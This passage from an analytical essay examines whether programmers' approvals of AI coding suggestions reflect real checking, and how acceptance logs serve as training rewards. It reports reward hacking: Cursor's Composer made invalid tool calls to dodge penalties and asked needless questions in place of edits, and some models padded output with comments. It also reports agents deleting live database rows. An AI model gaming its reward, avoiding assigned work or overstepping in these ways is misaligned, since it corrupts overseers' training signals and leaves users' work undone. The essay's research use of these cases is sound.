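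Standing permissions also make the 97% harder to interpret, because that figure covers only the prompts that still appear. People tend to write rules for commands they often approve, so the remaining prompts should be less routine, and an attentive user should refuse a larger share of them. But the users who still see many prompts may be the cautious ones who chose not to write rules.

Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a news report on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. A count of approvals would miss these interruptions.

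### Why a high approval rate proves little

Because most commands are probably safe, the 97% doesn't prove that users approve by reflex, and a calculation shows how little it can tell us. Let *p* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous commands that a user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless commands that they refuse for some other reason, such as wanting a different approach. Then

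approval rate = 1 − *pr* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose one command in 200 is dangerous and users refuse 2.8% of the harmless ones. A user who refuses every dangerous command (*r* = 1) approves 96.7% of prompts, and a user who approves every dangerous command (*r* = 0) approves 97.2%. Both figures round to 97%, so an approval rate reported to the nearest percent would not distinguish these users.

Nobody has published the value of *p*, but it is probably small. When Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer in March, it used 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees as a sample of harmless behaviour. It could collect only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, partly because a case can be included only if somebody catches the agent attempting something dangerous.

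If *p* is that low, most refusals can't be about danger. In the example, refusals of harmless commands make up at least 85% of all refusals, even for the vigilant user. Users presumably refuse many commands because the agent is taking the wrong approach to the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. That distinction would also help anyone who trains on these logs.

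Plans give users more to object to than commands do. A plan covers the whole task in plain language, so a user can easily find something to change, and asking for changes takes little effort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that plans and displays of changed lines give users the most information to judge, while the usual prompt shows one raw command and gives them the least. Part of the gap between 39% and 3% may therefore come from the prompts rather than from users' laziness. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so someone could read that prompt carefully and learn almost nothing about the risk.

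That paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that told them too little. People write such reports only when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't show how often approval prevents damage.

### A planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran.

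The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that they refused. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points.

This is a much better test of vigilance than the 97%, because harmless commands no longer obscure the dangerous ones. The study measures *r* in the formula directly, but it doesn't report how often the same testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused about 3% of those, as Claude Code's users do, then 13.6% means that a minority recognised the danger and acted on it. If they refused more, even 13.6% overstates how many noticed.

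Testers who met the planted command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts, so by that point the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

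The test environment probably made people less careful than they would be at home. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted folder wouldn't have affected them. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, *L*, the time lost if an error goes unnoticed, was therefore close to zero, and approving quickly was a sensible way to finish a paid task. They may also have assumed that no study would let them do real harm. On the other hand, people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real mistakes.

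Anthropic published these results in the post promoting auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The gap, 89% against 13.6%, is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with considerable bias. But the comparison is with an average tester in an artificial setting. In March, the company had written that its automatic reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

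### Approvals of harmful actions in real sessions

The company also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

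Unlike the tester study, the logs cover real projects with real consequences. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. Many users also have standing permissions, so some harmful actions in manual mode may have gone ahead without a prompt, and a person did not necessarily click "approve" before each one.

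*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment conducted outside Anthropic, supports the company's result. It compared approving each action, leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer, and writing rules in advance. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, with prompts that described each action without recommending approval. The rules that participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. Most of the overreaching actions that got through did so because the agent asked and the participant explicitly approved, rather than because the rules let them through unseen.

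## What programmers say about their checking, compared with measurement

Researchers can also ask programmers whether they check an assistant's code. Surveys can reach people working on their own projects and cover their intentions, which logs don't record. But programmers may not know how they behave, or may not want to admit it. In a few cases, researchers can compare the answers with measurements.

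### Surveys of checking habits

In October 2025, Sonar, which sells tools that check code for faults, surveyed 1,149 developers worldwide who had used AI at work in the previous year. According to its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, and only 48% always check it before committing it.

Sonar's survey used a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". For the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct", 4% completely agreed, and Sonar counted the other 96% as distrusting the code, including people who somewhat agreed. For the statement about always checking code before committing it, 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed and 14% disagreed. Sonar counted only the 48% as always checking. Both choices are defensible, but they make the problem look as large as the data allow.

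Press coverage exaggerated how many developers skip checking. Three-quarters of those surveyed agreed at least somewhat that they always check, but the headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* says that nearly half "don't check AI-generated code", and that 38% blame the time it takes. The 38% had said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, not that they skip the review for that reason.

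Even the 48% is hard to interpret, because the statement doesn't define checking. One developer might mean reading every line, and another might mean running the program once. It also refers to checking before a commit, which comes after suggestions are accepted. A developer who accepts 40 suggestions unread and then reviews all the changes before committing can truthfully claim to always check.

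Sonar benefits if readers conclude that developers distrust AI code and check too little of it. It also advertises that users of its product SonarQube are 44% less likely to report outages caused by AI code, but teams that buy a checking tool may already have been more careful. Cloudsmith, which sells software for managing code packages, asked a different question in its 2025 survey and got a different result. ITPro reports that 67% of respondents said they actively review code before deploying it.

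*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write programs for their research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded it, and the researchers had no product to sell. Nearly all the respondents worked at American universities, and graduate students were the largest group. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and online communities, so the sample isn't random.

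O'Brien and colleagues asked people how they evaluate AI output but left the answers out of the paper to save space. The general habits they do report suggest that people used few formal checks, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. About 22% of the scientists weren't familiar with version control, testing, code review or continuous integration (running tests automatically whenever code changes). For each of the three kinds of test in the survey, fewer than half of the people who knew it used it regularly. Scientists may still check informally, for example by comparing a result with what they expected, and a question about testing would miss that.

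### Feeling productive and accepting a lot

Survey answers are more informative when researchers can match them to each person's log. In a GitHub study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage data. Users rated 12 statements from 1 to 5, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity.

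Of all the logged measures, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. That accounts for about 6% of the variation between users (0.24 squared). If both followed a bell curve, then of two users picked at random, the one with the higher acceptance rate would also feel more productive about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

On average, 46% of a user's accepted suggestions were still unchanged after ten minutes, and that share did not correlate with how productive the user felt. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but they point out that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer rewrites it. That is a sensible view, and it also means that users can be pleased with a tool whose code they mostly have to change.

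The correlation between acceptance rate and perceived productivity doesn't make acceptance rate a measure of quality or care, since nobody in the study checked the code for errors. A programmer who accepts suggestions unread gets more code per hour and notices the speed immediately, while any mistakes appear later, if at all. Careless acceptance could therefore raise both the acceptance rate and the feeling of productivity, as could good suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably not be any more productive. They also warn against treating the rate as the sole criterion of quality. A company could increase it by cutting each suggestion in half, which would turn one acceptance into two.

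O'Brien and colleagues adapted the same questionnaire for the scientists they surveyed. They had no logs, so they asked how many lines of generated code people typically accept at once. The number of lines predicted perceived productivity better than anything else in the survey (a correlation of 0.31), and people who accepted more than 100 lines at a time felt the most productive. Scientists who used practices such as testing and code review less, and those with less programming experience, also felt more productive.

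Automation bias would explain this pattern, because people with no routine for checking code would see the benefits of AI-generated code and miss its faults. O'Brien and colleagues also consider less worrying explanations. Beginners may really gain more from AI, and some scientists said they generate long drafts intending to rewrite them. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

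More than 80% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals told Google's DORA research team that AI had raised their productivity. But according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, the same team found that heavier AI use was associated with more frequent rollbacks and repairs of released code.

### Developers who say they read every line

The best counter-example to careless acceptance comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each one. Most developers used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

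The 16 developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. In the exit survey, 12 of them (75%) said they typically read every line of the AI code they used, rather than skimming it or checking only its output. All 16 reported having to modify AI code, and nine said they often made major changes. In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which would be roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

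These developers had strong reasons to be careful. They knew the code well and would have to live with any mistakes, and another developer usually reviewed their changes. An undetected error would take up a lot of their time, which makes checking more worthwhile under the earlier rule. Some evidence also suggests that their care worked. After a colleague's review, they spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers saw no obvious drop in the quality of the work.

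The same developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they predicted that it would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. It had increased the time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they thought it was faster.

The table compares what these developers reported with what the researchers measured.

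| Subject | Developers' report | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on time per task | 20% less | 19% more |
| Slowdown on tasks with recordings | 24%, from their own time logs | 25%, from the recordings |
| Length of tasks with AI | Forecasts made beforehand | Correlation of 0.64 with actual times |
| Reading AI code | 75% typically read every line they used | 9% of time spent reviewing and cleaning up |

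The programmers kept accurate time logs and could tell long tasks from short ones in advance. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which they never saw because nobody did the same task twice. Whether they read every line is a simpler question about their own behaviour, so their answers to it deserve more trust than their estimates of speed. The recordings can't show whether those answers are true, because the paper doesn't report how much AI code went into each task.

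### The follow-up and the people who dropped out

The trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR began a second one that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (margin of error from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

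METR considers these estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that stayed in the trial were unusual. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

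The developers who refuse to work without AI may be the ones who depend on it most, and perhaps the ones who read its code least. The trial doesn't show whether this is true, but the habits of the 16 careful maintainers in early 2025 may not apply to the people who declined to join later.

In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the survey measured it. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR suggests this was because they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity.

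### Confidence, bias and mental effort

Programmers can misjudge the quality of their code as well as their speed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. The model is long obsolete, but in the newer experiments with planted errors, people were still about as confident when they had missed a mistake as when they had fixed it.

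Researchers can also judge what programmers do. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals think aloud while working for an hour each on their own or open-source projects. The researchers split the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading, editing or pasting in a suggestion, and decided whether each one reflected a cognitive bias. They judged 56.4% of the 808 actions involving a language model to be biased. The paper's totals imply about 44% for the other actions.

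Zhou and colleagues class automation bias under "suggester preference", a category that covered 102 of the actions involving a model and occurred in ten of the 14 sessions. One participant, who didn't want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete Python solution and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors, seven minutes later. The most common category was "instant gratification", meaning a preference for a quick result despite later problems. In one such case, a participant pasted in styling code without being sure it would work, and it broke the page.

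These labels depend heavily on the judgement of the researchers, who reached agreement by discussion, because a bias is harder to observe than a keystroke. Participants later undid 29.8% of the actions involving a model that were labelled as biased, almost the same as for all actions involving a model (29.5%), so the labels did little to predict which actions went wrong. For suggester preference, the figure was only 21.5%. Perhaps those suggestions were good and trusting them was reasonable, or perhaps people who don't check suggestions rarely find a reason to undo them within an hour.

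Zhou and colleagues also asked 22 other developers how often programmers behave in these ways, and the answers didn't closely match the sessions. The paper lists eight categories that most respondents thought happened often or always. Two of the eight never appeared in the observed sessions, and suggester preference, the second most common category in the sessions, isn't on the list. The mismatch is only suggestive because both the survey and the sessions involved so few people. But programmers may find it easier to recognise stubbornness or over-optimism in others than the habit of accepting what a tool says without checking it.

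Physiological measurements avoid both kinds of judgement. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark each do two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. They recorded brain activity and eye movements for everyone, and heart rate and skin conductance for the students in Italy. After each task, students rated their workload on six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

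During the first task, students with ChatGPT scored lower on a brain-wave ratio that rises with mental effort. During the second, they blinked more, and people tend to blink less when reading closely. Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs of lower engagement. However, each effect appeared in only one of the two tasks. The students with ChatGPT also had less code to write, so they could have been less engaged overall and still have checked its answers properly.

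The study by Burelli and colleagues offers little support for the idea that AI generally distorts people's sense of their own work. They compared workload ratings with scores for the finished code, and only one of the six scales, physical demand, was related to performance without AI but not with it. It's hard to see why physical demand would be the one that matters in a desk job, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

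### What self-reports can establish

Programmers are the best source on their own attitudes and intentions, such as whether they accepted a suggestion as a draft or meant to check it later. Some also act on their stated attitudes, like the developers who gave up paid work with METR to avoid working without AI. But programmers who intend to check a suggestion later may never do so.

Comparisons within one person are generally safer than comparisons between people, because people use rating scales differently. Two developers may check equally often, but one completely agrees that they "always" check and the other only somewhat agrees. The thoroughness ratings in the planted-error experiment with a coding agent had the same problem. Comparisons within one person can still be wrong, though. Developers in the METR trial compared their own work with and without AI and got the direction of the difference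 wrong. Asking someone whether they checked this suggestion more carefully than the last one is safer, because they reviewed both.

Surveys of checking habits also count each developer once, whereas a training set counts each accepted suggestion, and some developers accept far more than others. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, the median user accepted 293 suggestions in four weeks and the heaviest user accepted 5,851. Suppose half of a company's developers always check suggestions before accepting them, and the other half check one in four. If the careful half accept 20 suggestions a day each and the others accept 60, 44% of the accepted suggestions were checked. At a second company with the same checking habits, where the careful half accept 60 and the others 20, the figure is 81%, but a survey would give the same result for both companies.

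## Acceptance as a training reward

Several companies have described how they use programmers' decisions to improve their assistants. Some train a small filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. Some collect examples from logs for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to imitate them. Others turn each acceptance into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a numerical score for each output and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

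### Filters that hide unpromising suggestions

A filter like the one Al Awad and colleagues tested leaves the code model unchanged and withholds suggestions whose predicted chance of acceptance is too low.

Mozannar and colleagues worked out how low is too low by comparing time costs. Suppose a programmer would take *W* seconds to write some code by hand, *V* seconds to check a suggestion and *E* seconds to edit it after accepting. Without a suggestion they spend *W*. With one, they spend *V* on checking, and then either *E* if they accept it (with probability *p*) or *W* if they don't. Showing the suggestion saves time when

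*V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* < *W*, or *p* > *V* / (*W* − *E*).

If checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, editing it 4 and writing the code by hand 20, the threshold is 4/(20 − 4), or 25%. The full calculation also includes time spent waiting for the suggestion.

For people who don't check suggestions, *V* is close to zero, so almost any suggestion seems worth showing under the formula, unless *E* includes the time they will later spend repairing mistakes. The team couldn't predict checking times well from logs, so their filter uses only *p*.

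They trained it on the same logs, which cover two weeks of Python work by the 535 programmers, all at Microsoft. Before the tool generates a suggestion, one model uses the code and the programmer's recent decisions to predict whether the programmer will accept it. If the outcome is already clear, for example because the programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, the tool doesn't generate another. Otherwise, a second model judges the finished suggestion.

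The team then applied the filter to logs they had set aside. At a cautious setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. At a less cautious setting, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The team calculated that this setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but warned that this is probably an overestimate.

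The paper's formula also mistakenly subtracts 4.6% of the acceptances instead of 4.6 acceptances per 100 suggestions. Programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would hide 52.9, including 4.6 that they had accepted, which leaves 17.9 acceptances out of 47.1, or 38%. It would therefore hide about a fifth of the suggestions that people accepted. That is a loss if they had read those suggestions and wanted them, and possibly a gain if they had pressed Tab without looking.

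*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested on live users. A "trigger" model decides whether to generate a suggestion, and a "filter" model decides whether to show it. Both learn from logs in which accepted suggestions are positive examples and ignored or rejected ones are negative. The table shows the relative changes when JetBrains switched each model on for a random group of users. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

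| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Explicit cancellations per suggestion shown | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code that came from suggestions | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

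The filter raised the acceptance rate by between a third and a half, but the assistant's share of the code fell in every test. None of the three drops with the filter is convincing alone, but together they fit the company's tests on past logs, which also showed that filters hide some useful completions. The filter group also had fixed rules that hid code that wouldn't compile, so the higher acceptance rate wasn't due to the learned model alone.

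Filters also affect the data used to train later filters. JetBrains has to turn off the old filter while collecting training data, because otherwise the logs would contain only suggestions that the old filter had let through.

An earlier filter used a second signal besides acceptance. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) trained on 200,000 interactions with a university's own plugin. They counted a suggestion as wanted if the programmer had requested it with a keyboard shortcut, even if the programmer then rejected it. They did this partly because optimising for acceptance alone tends to favour short suggestions. A request is better evidence of attention than a Tab press, since a programmer who has just asked for a suggestion is probably waiting to read it, but it isn't evidence that the code was good.

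### Fine-tuning on logs

Companies that have published details of how they fine-tune on logs mostly chose training examples other than accepted suggestions, although training the model to reproduce those suggestions would be the simplest method.

GitHub first trained its next-edit model, which predicts a programmer's next change anywhere near the cursor, on pull requests. That model was too cautious and often did nothing, because pull requests show finished code without the steps that led to it. GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company, which also include moments when the model should suggest nothing. A model trained on these recordings imitates people's own edits, so careless acceptances matter less, although the recordings could contain some if the volunteers had an assistant running.

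Google uses logs from its internal editor in a similar way. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes reconstructing each session as a series of snapshots and looking for places where a program failed to build and later built successfully. The changes in between become an example of a fix. This gave Google millions of examples without anyone labelling them. The evidence for each is a successful build, which doesn't depend on whether the programmer was paying attention, though a program can build and still give wrong answers.

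Microsoft tried to select training examples with rules based on recorded outcomes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules let in weak edits and excluded useful ones, so the team also had a language model judge each example. For one stage of training JetBrains's completion model, *Mellum* (2025) describes generating several versions of the same completion, having a language model score them without using users' decisions, and training the completion model to prefer the better ones.

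### Cursor Tab's two-hour loop

Cursor's inline assistant, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, is the clearest published case of acceptance as a direct reward. Cursor explained the method in September 2025 in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

They first considered a separate filter. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar had found one inside Copilot that scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. One feature was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, so a habit of pressing Tab could have brought more suggestions. Cursor decided to train Tab itself to hold back, using this cycle:

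1. The programmer types or moves the cursor, and Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
2. Cursor logs whether the programmer accepts the suggestion.
3. The training program converts that response into a reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely in similar situations and outputs with low rewards become less likely.
5. Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their responses to it.

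Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. The speed matters because the method of calculating the update assumes that the data are users' responses to the version being updated, not to an earlier one.

In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

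0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is above zero only when *p* is above 25%. For example, if programmers accept 40 out of 100 suggestions, the model's total reward is 30 − 15 = 15. If they accept 20, the total is 15 − 20 = −5, which is less than the zero it would get for showing nothing.

The penalty for rejection creates the threshold. If an acceptance earned 1 and a rejection 0, showing a suggestion would never reduce the reward, and the model would learn to show one whenever it had any chance of acceptance. A developer could set a different threshold *t* by giving acceptances a reward of 1 − *t* and rejections −*t*. Unread acceptances also count towards *p*, so they can raise a suggestion above the 25% threshold.

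Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of acceptances probably hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, leaving 49 unaccepted instead of 70. This clearly benefits users who find suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

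Jackson and colleagues don't define a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's loop, counts pressing Tab as an acceptance, and making another edit or not pressing Tab within ten seconds as a rejection. Under this rule, a programmer accepts the code by pressing Tab after half a second and rejects it by still studying it after eleven seconds. Students in the Clover experiment took 12.2 seconds on average to act on a suggestion.

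### Training an agent on what users keep

In 2026, Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release.

Cursor compared the result with the previous version on two measures other than a key press. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Cursor doesn't give margins of error for these small changes. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in complaints.

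During training, Composer found a way to avoid penalties without doing better work. Agents use tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

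In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor hasn't published the values, but under the simplified rewards from Tab, an edit with a 15% chance of success would earn −0.10 on average, and a question would earn 0. Cursor wants Tab to stay silent in that situation, but someone who has given an agent a task wants it done. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

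### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance rate

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reported that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which wasn't what developers needed.

Suppose a model gets each line right 80% of the time, and a careful programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. The programmer would accept 80% of one-line suggestions but only 41% of four-line ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The model would get a higher acceptance rate by offering the same code one line at a time, even though the programmer would have to make four decisions instead of one.

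Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion. They then cut off correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point and had the model rate the pieces. When part of the solution was already in the file, the top-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. All the pieces came from correct solutions, so the high ratings reflected brevity rather than correctness. But the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short to begin with.

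GitHub now also aims to increase the number of accepted and retained characters. If each line in the example has 40 characters, a one-line suggestion adds 32 characters on average and a four-line suggestion adds about 66, so the longer one scores higher. GitHub reported a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate for its new model. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, also advertises volume, promising "25-75% more accepted code" in the title of *Windsurf Tab v2*.

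An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model added too many comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores). GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say whether this reward counted retained characters, but a reward that did would have a similar weakness, because comments add characters and can't make a program crash, so users have little reason to delete them.

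### Acceptance at one remove

In Microsoft's November 2026 report on Copilot's newest inline model, users' decisions no longer set the reward directly. Rules check that each suggestion is valid, for instance that it doesn't stop working code from compiling, and a language model grades its quality. The suggestion then gets a reward of 1 or 0.

Acceptances still influence the grader. Gong and colleagues collected equal numbers of situations in which users had accepted an earlier suggestion, rejected one, or received none. An AI agent studied samples where the grader's verdicts agreed or disagreed with these records, then rewrote the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, assuming the records are correct.

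Suppose a user accepted `return sum(values) / len(values)` without reading it, and the grader failed it because an empty list would crash the program. The procedure would record the grader's verdict as a mistake, giving the agent a reason to make the instructions more lenient. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that these signals are noisy. Any one acceptance probably has little effect, since the instructions are general and the grader applies many other criteria.

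The team also tried a bonus for responses with several edits. Models trained with it made slightly more edits (a median of 1.41 per response, compared with 1.33), but their suggestions got worse, and they padded responses with meaningless edits such as trivial comments. The team dropped the bonus. This case and GitHub's earlier one show that a model can exploit a grader or a hand-written rule, not only users' key presses, so replacing acceptances with a grader doesn't remove the problem.

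In the live tests, the number of acceptances was a poor measure of how much code users kept. The new model replaced two older ones. When Microsoft tested it without changing the editor, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (2.9% more, which could be chance), but they had kept 13.3% fewer characters after 30 seconds and 11.6% fewer after five minutes. This happened even though the team had added a second grader to fail incomplete suggestions, such as a function's first line without its body. After changes to the editor, the loss shrank to about 3%, which could also be chance.

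Dismissals also depended on the editor, which could show an ignored suggestion again in a different visual form. Stopping this reduced dismissals by 22.4% without changing the model. Training on the extra dismissals would have penalised the model for the editor's behaviour.

### The missing measurement

These reports make a good case that acceptance is a poor target by itself. An assistant's developers can raise it by shortening suggestions, hiding some of them or changing the display, and models can find gaps in the rewards that companies base on users' responses. The reports don't give the share of accepted suggestions that anybody had read, and it can't be worked out from their measures.

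Microsoft tested turning off an editor feature that shows the first part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and fills in the rest afterwards. Without it, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions but kept only 1.3% fewer characters after 30 seconds, and the drop in characters kept was well within chance. The early display may give people more time to read, which would make the extra acceptances better evidence about the code. Or people may press Tab on a promising start before seeing the rest, which would make those acceptances worse evidence.

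Users may accept some suggestions by accident. Microsoft surveyed about 200 of the new model's most active internal users, and 25 replied. Of the 16 who wrote comments, six complained about friction with the editor, including suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key. Because Microsoft asked for problems, the comments are weak evidence of how common accidental acceptances are, but a log would not distinguish them from deliberate ones.

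Cursor argues that training on real users makes cheating harder, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each attempt to game the reward "becomes a bug report". This holds for faults that users notice. Users who haven't read an edit won't send a dissatisfied message about a mistake in it until the mistake causes trouble, and meanwhile the edit counts as persisting. Retention measures generally have this weakness. Users could notice Composer's excessive questions, but Cursor still detected that problem by monitoring the rate of edits.

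The company expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That seems right for errors that show up in the result. But approval from users who check only the result, like the engineers who checked Cline's spreadsheet but not its script, would still be weak evidence about the code.

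## How unread decisions distort the reward

Any large log of acceptances contains some that nobody thought about. How much they harm training depends on which suggestions were accepted this way. If programmers are equally likely to accept good and bad code without reading it, the unread decisions mostly add noise, which a company with enough users can average out. But if programmers read some kinds of code less closely than others, training can push the model toward worse code.

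### A model of one decision

A small model shows when each of these happens. It is an illustration with invented numbers, since no developer of a coding assistant seems to have published the real ones. It needs three probabilities for each suggestion:

- *e*, the chance that the programmer examines the suggestion, meaning that they give it some scrutiny before deciding
- *q*, the chance that they endorse it once they have examined it
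- *d*, the chance that they accept it without examining it

The chance of acceptance, *a*, is then

*a* = *eq* + (1 − *e*)*d*.

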